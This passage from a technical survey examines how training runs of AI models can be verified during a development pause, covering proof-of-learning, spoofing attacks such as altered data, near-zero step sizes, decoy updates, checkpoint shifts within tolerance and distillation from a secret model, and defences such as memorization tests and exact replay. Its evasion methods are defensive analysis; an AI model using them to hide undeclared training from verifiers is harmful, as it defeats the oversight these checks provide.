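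Each forged step takes 31 gradient computations, one for the update and three for each of ten rounds of altering the images. The honest run took 78,000, so by this count the forger saves compute if its transcript has fewer than about 2,516 steps. A transcript of 1,000 steps would take about 40 percent of the honest computation. A third version saved more by altering all the batches in an interval together. Zhang and colleagues measured how many steps a forged transcript could have while still passing and taking less time than honest training:

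| Data and model | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 1,000–4,000 | 1,000–6,000 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 1,300–1,700 | 1,500–4,000 |
| Ten ImageNet classes, ResNet-18 | 500–3,000 | 500–18,000 |

The forger could still finish faster than the honest trainer when the forger used the weakest of four graphics processors and the honest trainer used the strongest. The changes to the images were invisible to the eye. The attack also worked when the forger and the honest trainer used separate parts of CIFAR-10, so a verifier could not catch the forger by comparing the two datasets.

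All these experiments used images, whose pixels a forger can shift by tiny amounts. Text consists of discrete tokens, so the method would be harder to apply to a language model, and Zhang and colleagues did not try.

### Did the attack depend on the settings?

In their blog reply, Fang and colleagues objected that Zhang's team had let the attacker choose the checkpoint interval, which was 100 steps. With an interval of 10 steps, the attack failed on CIFAR-100 because the tolerance was lower and the altered images changed the model's weights by more than it allowed. According to Fang and colleagues, some change is unavoidable because training programs add small constants to certain calculations for numerical stability, so even a perfect prediction produces a small update.

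This objection is sound for the settings they tested. In the CIFAR-100 attack, the tolerance was a tenth of the distance between unrelated models, which is very loose. But the 100-step checkpoint interval that the attack beat was stricter than recommended. Zhang and colleagues note that the inventors had suggested one checkpoint per epoch, or every 390 steps. Shortening the interval from 100 steps to 10 would also take ten times as much storage.

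The reply's other defence was to publish only a hash of the training data, so that a thief would have no data to alter. This would not stop a paused developer, which already has the data.

The blog post concluded that the problems were "easily addressed" if the attacker could not access the data. The same group's next paper undermined that conclusion by presenting an attack that needs no training data and works at any checkpoint interval.

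### Updates smaller than the tolerance

Fang and colleagues call their new attack the infinitesimal update attack. It exploits the assumption that one fixed tolerance suits a whole run. The forger again spaces its checkpoints closer together than δ, but declares a step size η close to zero instead of altering the data. When the verifier repeats an interval, the weights hardly move, whatever the data are, so the result is within δ of the next checkpoint.

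Suppose the forger's starting weights are 70 away from the stolen ones and the tolerance δ is 0.7. With 2,000 equal gaps between checkpoints, each gap is 0.035, a twentieth of the tolerance. Every re-run would miss the next checkpoint by about 0.035 and pass, even though the forger had done no training.

With the new attack, forging each checkpoint takes no more computation than running the model forwards once. By the paper's estimate, the second version of Zhang's attack needs (43n + 1)·k such runs per checkpoint, where n is the number of rounds of alteration and k is the checkpoint interval, or 43,100 runs for n = 10 and k = 100. The new attack passed even when the verifier re-ran every interval with a tolerance of 0.008 times the distance between unrelated models.

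A verifier can't simply reject small updates, because developers often reduce η towards the end of honest training. Fang and colleagues instead suggest a tolerance that shrinks with the update:

‖g − g′‖ < α·min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

where g is the change in weights in the transcript, g′ is the change that the re-run produces, ‖·‖ is length and α is a constant. If α is 1, the two changes must point within 60 degrees of each other. In the example, g′ is almost zero, so the tolerance is almost zero too and the spoof fails. In the paper's experiments, this rule rejected both the new attack and Zhang's. An honest model trained with a step size 100 times smaller than usual still passed in all five runs.

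Used alone, however, this rule could let more undeclared training through. In the earlier ten-checkpoint example, five secret steps made the re-run miss by 1.1 in an interval where the weights moved 2.6, so they were detected under the fixed tolerance of 0.7. With α = 1, the tolerance for that interval would be at least 1.5, so the secret steps would pass. A verifier checking a pause should therefore enforce both limits.

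### Genuine updates as decoys

A second attack from the same paper, which the inventors of proof-of-learning had foreseen, exploits a verifier that re-runs only the Q largest updates in each epoch. The forger makes Q genuine updates with a large step size and fills in the rest of the epoch by interpolating linearly between checkpoints. With Q set to 5, the verifier always picked the five genuine updates and found nothing wrong.

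If the transcript has a checkpoint for every step, the forger does real training on only 5 of the 390 steps in each epoch. A single random check would have a 98.7 percent chance of landing on a false step, so random checks would expose the forgery almost immediately. The chance is this high because a thief has to invent nearly the whole transcript.

A paused developer might need to falsify only one interval. If one of 390 intervals is false, five random checks have a 1.3 percent chance of finding it, and the verifier would have to re-run 371 intervals to raise that chance to 95 percent. Random selection is therefore a poor defence against a short burst of undeclared training, although it is a good one against model theft.

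### Why nobody can prove the method secure

Fang and colleagues argue that nobody can currently prove that a better choice of tolerance and checks would make proof-of-learning secure, because such a proof would depend on unsolved problems in optimization theory.

Hardware noise makes it hard for the verifier to set a tolerance. For any share of honest steps the verifier wants to accept, a smallest suitable tolerance provably exists. To find it, the verifier would need to know how the noise affects the weights at each point in training, and no adequate model of this exists. Even the best tolerance would not be enough if false updates can lie as close to the expected result as honest ones do.

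Choosing which steps to check is just as hard. The verifier needs a "representative" subset, which must contain a false update whenever the full transcript contains one. Finding such a subset requires knowing which updates the final model depends on, and this is still an open question in research on training algorithms.

The last problem is that someone who knows the final weights might be able to construct a completely valid transcript with less compute than honest training. Re-running the training steps could not expose this, because every step would be real. A neural network's error has many low points, and nobody knows whether having the location of one provides a shortcut to it.

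Fang and colleagues looked for such a shortcut in several ways:

- They searched for an order of the training data that would steer a new model towards the stolen one, but no single image moved it any closer.
- They generated synthetic data for the same purpose. Reducing the distance to the stolen weights tended to work against ordinary training, so the two goals often conflicted.
- They designed a training algorithm that combined past updates to approach the stolen weights. The distance shrank steadily but was still large after as much compute as honest training.

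They believe no such method exists for deep networks today, but they do not claim to have ruled one out. Their failed attempts give less reassurance about a pause, because they started from an unrelated model and tried to reach the stolen weights. A paused developer would start from its own snapshot, and its secret training would already have produced a path from there to the new weights.

### A formal model and a test without the training data

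In *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to stop the cycle of attacks and repairs by defining what an attacker can do. They assume the attacker may have the finished weights, the training data and even the random seed. They sort attacks by whether the attacker falsifies the training program or the data, and by whether the attacker produces the checkpoints by running the declared program or invents them first.

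The model assumes that no training program takes less compute than the honest one unless it uses the stolen weights, and that finding data that force a chosen update always takes more compute than running one update. Zhang's attack is consistent with the second assumption, since it computes 31 gradients for each step and saves compute by using fewer steps.

Unlike the inventors of proof-of-learning, Chang and colleagues assume that the prover submits its training method as an executable program, whose inner workings are hard to inspect. That allows a simple fraud. The program adds the distance to the stolen weights W* to the ordinary error measure L:

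L′ = L + α·d(W, W*)

Here W is the current weights and α sets the strength of the pull toward W*. If α is large, training moves the weights quickly toward W*. The verifier gets the same result when it re-runs the program, because the computation really happened.

They report that the earlier attacks on replay-based proof-of-learning remain unfixed. They also broke a scheme that keeps the prover's data private by examining only statistics of the checkpoints. To forge a transcript, they trained backwards from the stolen model towards the honest run's random initial weights, using wrongly labelled data. With checkpoints five epochs apart, the forged and honest transcripts had identical values on five of the six statistics. The sixth, the largest distance between neighbouring checkpoints, should have been lower for the honest transcript, but it was 0.021 for the honest transcript and 0.019 for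 the forgery.

Their own scheme also keeps the data private. It assumes that honest training leaves more information about the data in the path of the weights than a forgery does. The verifier creates synthetic images and adjusts them until training on them reproduces parts of the submitted path. It then trains three new models on those images and tests them on real ones. If several provers claim the same model, the one whose transcript gives the highest average accuracy wins.

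The researchers tested seven forged transcripts on each of six combinations of model and dataset. The honest transcript always had the highest accuracy when the verifier created enough synthetic images, 500 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for CIFAR-100. In the closest case, its accuracy was only 1.07 times that of the best forgery. With 10 or 100 images, at least one forgery had higher accuracy in every CIFAR-10 test that ran successfully. The program with the stolen weights built in was usually the hardest to detect, because it differs least from real training.

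Chang and colleagues report no running times for the verifier. In their tests, it ran 300 rounds of adjustment and trained three models for each transcript, and they expect its workload to be heavy for large language models. They also have not proved that their implementation always picks the right prover.

The scheme is poorly suited to verifying a training pause, because it compares rival transcripts and the verifier would have only one, from a single developer. Undeclared training on real data would also probably score well, because it would leave as much information in the weights as declared training.

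### Repairs from 2024 to 2026

Some newer schemes still re-run parts of the training but change the prover's incentives. In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), the prover posts hashes of its weights before verification, and the verifier checks a few stages of training. If two of the checked stages are dishonest, the prover still has a 25 percent chance of passing, and each additional dishonest stage among those checked halves that chance. The number of checks grows only with the logarithm of the number of stages, because the scheme aims to make cheating unprofitable rather than impossible. That may be enough when the prover wants a fee for its work, but a developer that expected a decisive lead from secret training might accept the risk.

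*PoLO* (2025) verifies training without re-runs. At each stage, the developer embeds a watermark (a hidden pattern in the weights) derived from the previous stage. The verifier checks for the correct watermark and tests the model's accuracy. Attacks that exploit re-runs therefore do not apply, although this follows from the design and not from an experiment. Neither check measures how much training took place within a stage, so a developer could train for longer than it declared and still embed the correct watermark.

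*PoTS* (2025) has an auditor check individual steps while a language model is still training, to catch hidden backdoors early. This also prevents a forger from waiting until it has the final weights and then writing a history to fit them. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* similarly has the trainer commit to its data and trajectory beforehand.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) probably offers the most complete repair so far. Its system records a fingerprint of the weights before and after every training step and links the records in a signed chain. The fingerprint after one step must match the fingerprint before the next, so extra training between them should break the chain. The system also re-runs randomly chosen steps and is designed to reproduce them exactly, which would leave no error tolerance for a forger to exploit.

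In simplified form, if the system re-runs each step with probability p, it misses all k false steps with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. At p = 1 percent, 500 false steps would all go undetected about 0.7 percent of the time, but a single false step would go undetected 99 percent of the time. In a run with a model of about two billion parameters, the system increased training time by at most 19 percent and memory use by at most 11 percent.

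The weak point is the program that signs the records, because it runs on the trainer's machine. The formal proof assumes this program has secure attestation. The faster practical version relies on obfuscated code and assumes the trainer can't forge or modify it. Liu and Sharma mainly want to make published machine-learning results more trustworthy, and for that purpose the assumption may be reasonable. But a company with full control of its hardware and a strong motive to cheat could put much more effort into breaking the code.

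### Which attacks would help a paused developer?

Unlike a thief, a developer that has paused training can spend a lot of compute on a forgery, but it can't choose a convenient starting point because the snapshot's hash is already public.

| Attack | Helps a thief? | Helps hide undeclared training? |
|---|---|---|
| Altered data | Yes | Yes, unless the data were fixed in advance |
| Near-zero step size | Yes | Yes, if the tolerance is fixed and the developer chooses its own settings |
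| Genuine updates as decoys | Yes | Yes, if the verifier checks only the largest updates |
| Target weights built into the program | Yes | Yes, unless the verifier controls the code |
| Training backwards to a random start | Yes, if the verifier never sees the data | No, because the snapshot is the start |
| A rigged random start | Yes | No, for the same reason |

A developer could also exploit the tolerance in a way that these papers do not test, by carrying out the declared training but shifting each logged checkpoint by 0.6 towards the weights from its secret run. With a fixed tolerance of 0.7 and little noise, every interval would pass, even if the verifier re-ran them all. Over 100 intervals, the shifts could add up to 60, which is close to the distance of about 70 between unrelated ResNet-20 models. The relative tolerance would not catch these shifts in intervals where honest training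 moved the weights much further than 0.6.

It is unclear whether this would produce a good model, since the declared training might undo some of the shifts. A tighter tolerance of 0.1, which is still above the largest single-step error for ResNet-20, would limit the total shift to 10. The verifier could also compare the directions in which its re-runs differ from the recorded weights. Rounding errors should largely cancel out over many intervals, whereas deliberate shifts towards one set of weights would point in similar directions.

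## Verifying the data and compute behind a set of weights

Proof-of-learning is designed to detect false claims of training, but the verifier of a pause is looking for training that the transcript leaves out. The verifier therefore has to establish whether the transcript is the true history of the weights. Shavit defined this problem in 2023, and he and two colleagues then published a partial solution.

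### Proof-of-training-transcript

In Shavit's monitoring plan, chips occasionally save a hash of the weights in their memory, and the developer must later account for those weights. He calls this a proof-of-training-transcript. The transcript contains much the same records as a proof-of-learning.

A protocol consists of rules the developer follows when training and reporting, and tests the verifier runs. The tests must accept a true transcript with probability above 1 − δ₁, for some small δ₁. A spoof is a transcript whose data or settings differ from the true ones by more than an agreed amount. The protocol is "J-efficient" if the tests take at most J of computing time, and "F-hard" if nobody using less than F of computing time can produce a spoof that passes with more than a set probability.

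Proof-of-learning only has to defeat cheap forgeries, but Shavit wants F to be as high as possible, because a developer might pay twice the cost of a training run to break a rule undetected. The forger also starts with more information than a thief, because it trained the model and has the true transcript. Shavit concludes that the new problem appears strictly harder and leaves a secure solution to future work.

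The verifier has an advantage because the developer must commit to its transcript without knowing which tests it will face, and the verifier can keep some of them secret. Shavit compares this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which does not disclose all its methods for detecting nuclear activity.

### One long run reported as many short ones

Shavit points out that a developer could evade a limit on the size of a training run by reporting one long run as many short ones, each "initialized" with the weights where the previous one ended. Suppose a pause permits fine-tunes of up to 500 steps. A developer could train for 10,000 steps and report them as 20 consecutive fine-tunes, none of whose transcripts would exceed the limit. Each transcript would also pass a complete re-run, because the developer did all the training recorded in it.

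Shavit's remedy is to make every run start from weights that a public random-number generator produces from a short seed. The verifier can regenerate those weights, and a developer has no practical way to find a seed that produces a trained model.

This remedy doesn't work for training that is supposed to start from a snapshot. For that, the verifier can require each run to start from the snapshot or a logged descendant of it, and apply the limit to all the training since the snapshot. If a model was made by merging others, the verifier should count the training of every parent, because otherwise the developer could fine-tune 20 copies of the snapshot separately, each within the limit, and average them.

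Future hardware might add this up automatically. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes processors that attach a "receipt" to each intermediate result, stating how much computation went into it. An auditor could trace the receipts back to the random start and add up the total for the final weights. The auditor would then subtract the snapshot's total from that figure to bound the training done after the snapshot. According to the paper, the scheme needs fairly detailed tracking to avoid counting the same work twice.

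### Committing to the data and its order

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses a somewhat narrower problem, proof-of-training-data, in which the verifier must confirm which data produced the weights but need not confirm all the other settings. A valid protocol must reject any false dataset for which someone could feasibly construct a transcript, even if the forgery takes more compute than the training did. Choi and colleagues don't claim to meet this standard, and they describe their set of practical tests as an "opening proposal".

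A verifier who knows the data can also estimate the compute because, as Choi and colleagues note, the amount of compute used in training follows from the size of the dataset. A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so training a model with 124 million weights on 8.8 billion tokens takes about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. If the developer hides some of the data, the estimate will be too low.

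The developer first fixes its dataset, and the dataset then determines the randomness of the run. The seed is

s = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₐ) ‖ r)

where d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, H is a hash function and r is a 32-bit number that the developer chooses. Public generators turn s into the starting weights and a shuffled order for the data. The last examples in the shuffle stay out of training, and the verifier uses them for comparison.

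Changing one bit of one example produces a completely different order of training examples. This blocks the altered-data attack on proof-of-learning, where the forger adjusts images to push the weights in a chosen direction. To adjust an image this way, the forger has to know what the weights will be when the model sees it. The forger can't know this before the order is fixed, and changing the images afterwards changes the order. Examples that pushed any set of weights in the chosen direction would get around this defence, but Choi and colleagues knew of no way to make them.

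A developer can still try different values of r, out of about 4.3 billion, and pick an order it likes. In a pause, the two sides could replace r with a public random number that appears after the developer has logged its dataset. This would also show that any run using that order took place after the number appeared. The verifier then needs a way to check whether the weights were produced by training in the declared order.

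### Testing what the model remembers

Choi and colleagues found that language models do slightly better on text they have just trained on than on similar text they have never seen. They measure this for an example d and a checkpoint W as

M(d, W) = average of L(d′, W) over held-out examples d′ − L(d, W)

where L is the model's prediction error. The verifier then calculates how much this advantage grew over segment i, the stretch of training between two checkpoints:

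Δ(d, i) = M(d, Wᵢ) − M(d, Wᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the error on an example falls from 3.30 to 3.12 over the segment, while the average error on held-out text falls from 3.30 to 3.20. M then rises from 0 to 0.08, so Δ is 0.08.

To test the order, the verifier counts how many examples from the declared segment have a Δ above the median for all the training data. If the declared order is false, about half should be above it. Out of 100 examples, 65 or more would exceed the median by chance only about 0.2 percent of the time.

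A second test estimates how much declared data the developer left out:

λ = (share of the segment's examples with very low Δ) ÷ (share of held-out examples with very low Δ)

"Very low" might mean in the bottom tenth of the held-out examples. Omitted examples should behave like held-out ones, so if the developer skipped half the segment, at least 5 percent of the segment's examples should fall in that range, and λ would be at least 0.5. If only 0.4 percent fall there, λ is 0.04, and the developer probably skipped no more than 4 percent. The verifier can use a high λ to choose which segments to re-run, though it doesn't prove that anything is missing.

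In their main experiments, Choi and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights on web text for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also tested published checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models with a public data order, at 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion weights. On average, memorization at each checkpoint was strongest for the segment of data used just before it. The effect was clearer in larger models and weaker near the end of training, when the weight updates are small. In the 1-billion-weight Pythia model, a sample of 0.1 percent of the data was still enough to detect it at the end of training.

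The tests worked well against several kinds of false transcript:

- **Omitted data.** With a 1 percent sample, λ separated honest GPT-2 segments from segments that left out 5, 50 or 95 percent of the data. It gave no tight bound for the smallest Pythia model. For the largest, with 5,000 steps between checkpoints, honest segments scored about 0.05, so an omission of a few percent might go unnoticed there.
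- **Interpolated checkpoints.** The researchers chose false checkpoints between two real ones so that the error on held-out text fell smoothly. The memorization test still exposed them, because the false checkpoints showed no special memory of the latest data.
- **Two runs glued together.** Besides the jump in the weights that proof-of-learning already looks for, the model after the join had no memory of the earlier segments.

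These tests take about 1.3 percent as much compute as the original training, not counting any re-runs. The verifier measures errors on four samples, each equal to 1 percent of the data, and measuring the error on an example takes about a third as much compute as training on it.

Traces of the data order can last much longer than one segment. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) reports that the order of a Pythia model's earlier data was still detectable after 70,000 further steps (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁶⁶). A verifier that knew the snapshot's data order could use this to check whether a later model descends from the snapshot, but a descendant with extra secret training might also pass.

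### Extra data is harder to find

The memorization test can't detect undeclared data because the verifier doesn't have the hidden examples to test. Choi and colleagues added data to one segment of GPT-2's training at a time, either 50 percent more web text or 5 percent more data from the code-sharing site GitHub. The test detected neither addition. But the additions made the weights move unusually far during the segment, and when the researchers re-ran the segment on the declared data, the result clearly differed from the logged checkpoint.

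Re-running also exposed a data addition of 1/32 (about 3 percent) to the smallest Pythia model, but the unusual movement was visible only when the data was added in the middle of training. Choi and colleagues therefore have the verifier re-run every suspicious segment and some random ones. The random ones matter because if a developer added data to every segment, none would look unusual. Their defences would not catch the addition of "a modest amount of data within a small number of segments".

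Liu and Sharma found in 2026 that the memorization test could not reliably detect added sequences. Their own system, which uses signed records of training steps and re-runs 1 percent of the steps, detected additions almost every time when enough sequences had been added to poison a model.

Even a small percentage of added data could be a large amount of hidden training. Each GPT-2 segment contained about 490 million tokens, so the smallest addition, 5 percent, was about 25 million tokens. A paused developer could do an entire fine-tune with that much data.

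### A declared safety fine-tune

Suppose a developer with a trillion-weight model says that it has paused training except for one small safety fine-tune. It declares 500 steps with 128 examples each and saves a checkpoint every 50 steps, which makes ten segments of 6,400 examples. Another 1,000 examples stay out of training. At 400 tokens per example, the fine-tune covers 25.6 million tokens. The transcript would need the following entries:

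| Entry | What the developer supplies | What the verifier checks |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The snapshot and its optimizer values | Both match the hashes in the log |
| Data | All 65,000 examples and their sources | The developer logged their hash before training |
| Order | The seed and the public random number | They produce the declared order and held-out examples |
| Settings | Code, step sizes, error measure and hardware | They match a hash logged before training |
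| Checkpoints | The training state after every 50 steps | Memorization tests and re-runs |
| Other runs | Any failed or discarded fine-tunes | Their steps count towards the agreed limit |

If the developer secretly adds 3,200 extra examples to the seventh segment, the declared examples will still pass the memorization test. The weights should move further than usual, but this is harder to recognise with only ten segments to compare. A re-run of the seventh segment would probably expose the addition, because it enlarges the segment by 50 percent, the same proportion as the addition in the GPT-2 tests.

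The developer could avoid the unusual movement by replacing examples instead of adding them. Choi and colleagues warn that omitting data can hide an addition in this way. If the developer replaced 5 percent of a segment, a 1 percent sample would contain 64 examples, and only about three of them would not have been used in training. The verifier should therefore test all 6,400 examples in the segment.

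The verifier could also re-run the whole fine-tune, one segment at a time. Choi and colleagues reject complete re-runs because a government would need as much compute as all the developers it audits, but a small fine-tune needs far less. By the rule of thumb above, this one takes about 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations. Shavit's figure for an H100 is 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the re-run would take about 43 hours of H100 time at full speed and perhaps two or three times that in practice. A developer that asks for an exception to a pause could reasonably pay for this. The verifier would no longer have to choose the right segments to check, and the developer could hide only changes small enough to pass as rounding.

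### Changes within the tolerance

A 2026 test of such changes used a setting close to this example, in which a client hires an untrusted company to fine-tune a model from a declared checkpoint. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, had the company add a small undeclared update to each declared one:

g′ = g + λ·h

where g is the declared gradient, h is the gradient on hidden examples that teach the model a chosen wrong answer, and λ sets the strength of the hidden part. (This λ is unrelated to the omission score above.) For each verification method, they found the largest λ that would still pass.

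On Qwen3-4B, an open language model, the attack changed 86 percent of the targeted predictions when nobody checked the training, and the same share when the company had to pass a version of the memorization test. That version accepted values of λ around 1, the top of the range, so the hidden examples could influence the weights at close to full strength. Su and colleagues chose easy targets, the 100 correct predictions where the runner-up was closest to winning. They also tested the memorization score alone, without the re-runs that Choi and colleagues combine it with.

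Re-running training and comparing the resulting weights by distance, as in proof-of-learning, stopped more attacks on Qwen3-4B when the checkpoints were closer together. No attacks succeeded with a checkpoint after every step, but all of them did with 2,000 steps between checkpoints. On the image classifier ResNet-152, 60 percent of attacks succeeded even with a checkpoint after every step.

OVIG also re-runs intervals, but it compares gradients. The verifier uses the same batch to compute the gradient at the weights it reached and at the weights the company logged, then compares the two gradients number by number. The tolerance comes from honest runs on different graphics processors. No attack succeeded in these tests, even with 2,000 steps between checkpoints. When Su and colleagues reused a tolerance from one setup in another, the verifier rejected at most 1.1 percent of honest intervals.

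This would be a useful addition to the tests for a declared fine-tune. OVIG as a whole is less suitable for a pause, because it re-runs only a random sample of intervals and relies on a financial deposit to deter cheating. It also does not cover attacks on the optimizer's stored values, so the verifier would have to check those values separately.

### Reinforcement learning

Proof-of-training-data does not cover reinforcement learning, because the developer cannot commit to attempts the model has not yet made. Shavit saw the same difficulty and had no obvious solution.

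A developer could still commit to the tasks, the scoring code and the random seeds, and log each batch of attempts before training on it. Choi and colleagues suggest something similar for data that arrives in instalments, with a new seed for each instalment. That works if the developer can't tailor the data to the current weights. But in reinforcement learning, the developer knows the weights when it collects the attempts, so it could discard inconvenient attempts or insert text from another model.

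The verifier could try to regenerate some attempts, but this may require re-running part of the training. If the developer saves a checkpoint every 50 steps, for example, the attempts used at step 40 came from unsaved weights. The verifier would first have to repeat the earlier updates, and small rounding differences could then change the regenerated text. The memorization test might also be weaker here, because a model predicts its own writing well even before training on it. Choi and colleagues did not test this.

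### Data written by a secret model

Distillation could defeat every test in this section without a false entry. The developer could train an undeclared branch during the pause, use it to generate 65,000 excellent answers, commit to those answers as its safety data, and then fine-tune the snapshot on them as declared. The order would be right, the model would have memorized the right examples, and every re-run would match. Claim (3) would be true in a narrow sense, because the new weights came only from declared training, but they would contain some of what the branch learned.

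The verifier therefore has to know where the data came from. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* treats this as a separate task from proving training, which establishes which batches the developer used. Records of origin can establish which datasets it was allowed to use. If the developer says that a model wrote the data, it should name the model's logged weights so that the verifier can regenerate a sample. If it says that people wrote the data, the verifier needs other evidence, such as contracts and drafts.

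A simpler rule would allow only data that the developer logged before the pause began, since no model trained during the pause could have written it. But the developer then couldn't use new examples to fix a problem it discovered during the pause, and such a problem may be why it wanted a safety fine-tune.

### Who gets to see the data and weights

Proof-of-learning and the protocol by Choi and colleagues both require the developer to trust the verifier with its secrets. Shavit proposes a way to avoid this. The developer first hands over only hashes of its transcript. Later, it loads the real files onto a cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster checks the files against the hashes, runs the tests and reports whether they passed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a similar arrangement between countries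 and expects partial re-runs in a trusted data centre to verify practically all properties of a training run.

*OPEN-1B* (2026) removes the problem by publishing a model's data, training recipe and computations, so that anyone can check any step. A company with a secret frontier model would not do this, though it might publish a small safety dataset.

The trusted cluster must also be able to reproduce the developer's training, which may be impossible if the developer uses rare or proprietary chips. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could re-run a disputed segment on its own machines and save checkpoints more often. The verifier would pick one of the resulting shorter segments and repeat the request until the segment was short enough for the verifier to check. A segment of 1,000 steps might shrink to 100 and then to 10. The verifier would still have to allow for rounding differences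 at each stage.

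## Exact replay and zero-knowledge proofs of training

A verifier that could reproduce a training run bit for bit could compare hashes at each checkpoint, without allowing a tolerance δ that a forger could exploit. But two computers can follow the same instructions, with the same data and random seed, and still produce different weights.

### Three numbers, two sums

Suppose a chip adds 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in 32-bit arithmetic and stores the result in 16 bits. The exact sum is about 23.3828132, and the nearest numbers that fit in 16 bits are 23.375 and 23.390625. If the chip adds the numbers in the order given, it gets 23.3828144, just above the midpoint between those two, and stores 23.390625. If it adds 0.2 to 10.02 first, it gets exactly the midpoint, 23.3828125, and stores 23.375.

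The example comes from *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), which explains why different chips add numbers in different orders. A GPU splits a large calculation among thousands of threads. GPU types differ in the number and size of their computing units, so programs divide the work differently on each. Their memory caches also differ in size, and this affects which partial results are ready first. The researchers could repeat a run exactly on one type of GPU, but the same run on different types produced very different models, even with the software's deterministic settings switched on.

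Some current systems still accept recomputed values that don't exactly match the recorded ones. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides a fine-tune into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few steps. Secure hardware re-runs the blocks that the client selects, and the results only have to be close to the recorded values. Hashes show that nobody has changed those values since they were recorded. Recording slowed full fine-tuning of two language models, with 8 and 14 billion weights, by 14 to 36 percent. The system runs on ordinary equipment, which is an advantage for a company buying a fine-tune. During a pause, however, a developer could use the tolerance in each block to shift its checkpoints towards secretly trained weights, as it could with proof-of-learning.

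### Recording which way the numbers rounded

Srivastava and her co-authors remove the discrepancy by having the developer record how its numbers were rounded. They train in 64-bit arithmetic and round to 32 bits after every layer, both in the forward pass, which computes the model's outputs, and in the backward pass, which computes the gradient. Differences between chips first appear in the last few bits, so rounding usually erases them, but it fails when the two chips' results lie on opposite sides of a rounding boundary.

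For simplicity, suppose both sides round to whole numbers. The developer's chip computes 7.4999 and rounds it to 7, while the verifier's chip computes 7.5001 and would round it to 8. The developer has recorded "down", so the verifier also rounds down, and both continue from 7.

The verifier can't copy every direction, though. If the developer computes 6.9999 and the verifier computes 7.0001, both get 7 without help, and a verifier that followed the developer's "up" would get 8. The developer therefore records a direction only if its result is more than a threshold τ away from the rounded value, and otherwise records "ignore". The method works if

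d < 2τ and d < ε

where d is the largest difference between two chips' results for the same operation and ε is the gap between neighbouring rounded values.

With identical weights on both sides, hashes become useful again. The check has five steps:

1. The developer hashes its weights at agreed intervals and makes these hashes the leaves of a Merkle tree. It gives the verifier the root, the rounding log, the data, the settings and the random seed.
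2. The verifier repeats the whole run, following the log, and builds its own tree.
3. If the two roots match, every checkpoint matches and the check is over.
4. If they don't, the verifier asks for the two hashes just below the developer's root. If the left-hand hashes differ, the first disagreement is in the first half of the run. Otherwise it is in the second half. The verifier repeats this at each level of the tree.
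5. The search ends at two neighbouring checkpoints, where the two sides agree on the earlier one and disagree on the later one. A judge repeats only the training between them.

With 1,024 checkpoints, the search takes ten rounds. A developer that refuses to reveal a hash in time fails the audit. The procedure also protects the developer, because a verifier that claims the training was wrong has to identify an interval that a third party can check with little computing power.

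### What exact replay costs

Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, from scratch, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights, on Shakespeare. They used three types of NVIDIA GPU (the A40, Titan XP and RTX 2080 Ti), and every pairing gave identical weights. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the verifier.

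The rounding log takes up a lot of space. For GPT-2, it needed about 20 MB per step after compression. That is less than 1/140 of the storage needed to save the weights at every step, which proof-of-learning may require. For ResNet-50, it needed 91 to 96 MB per step, about as much as the weights, so the log for the full 78,200-step run would reach about 7 TB. The verifier had to correct only 20 to 25 roundings per step, so almost all of the log is unnecessary, but nobody can yet predict which entries the verifier will need.

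A developer that knows which GPU the verifier will use could still choose the direction of n borderline roundings, which gives 2ⁿ possible models. All of them would come from the declared data and settings, however, and differences from rounding were much smaller than those from shuffling the data differently. Five secret training steps would change the next hash, so the replay would not match it.

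Exact replay therefore stops spoofs that depend on a tolerance, including near-zero step sizes and shifted checkpoints, but not a developer that builds the target weights into its training program. Like any complete re-run, it is realistic only for a small declared fine-tune. The team left distributed training to future work.

### Deterministic training in 2026

If both sides have the same type of chip, they can fix the order of the additions and do without a rounding log. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the extra time this takes for Llama 7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, on eight H100 GPUs:

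| Tokens per sequence | Ordinary step | Deterministic step | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 531.8 ms | 540.3 ms | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 999.1 ms | 1,038.0 ms | 3.9% |
| 8,192 | 1,129.9 ms | 1,222.0 ms | 8.2% |

Most of the extra time goes into the backward pass of attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another, and that time grows with the length of the text.

Large runs often also split single matrix multiplications across several chips, which then add up their partial results. For transfers above 128 MB within one machine, the only settings that made these sums repeatable reduced bandwidth by 64 to 89 percent. The team estimates that this could lengthen each step by 6 to 10 percent, or by much less if the chips can keep computing during the transfers. They propose a custom program to avoid the bandwidth loss but have not yet tested one.

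Faulty chips are a separate problem. A chip sometimes flips a bit without reporting an error, about once every 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours according to studies the paper cites. A run of 10 million GPU-hours would therefore contain about 100 to 1,000 such errors, and each would change every later hash. A single flipped bit looks the same as deliberate tampering, so the agreed allowance for honest faults would have to include these errors. They matter less for a small fine-tune, because one that took 100 GPU-hours would have at most about a 1 percent chance of such an error.

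### Proofs that hide the data and the weights

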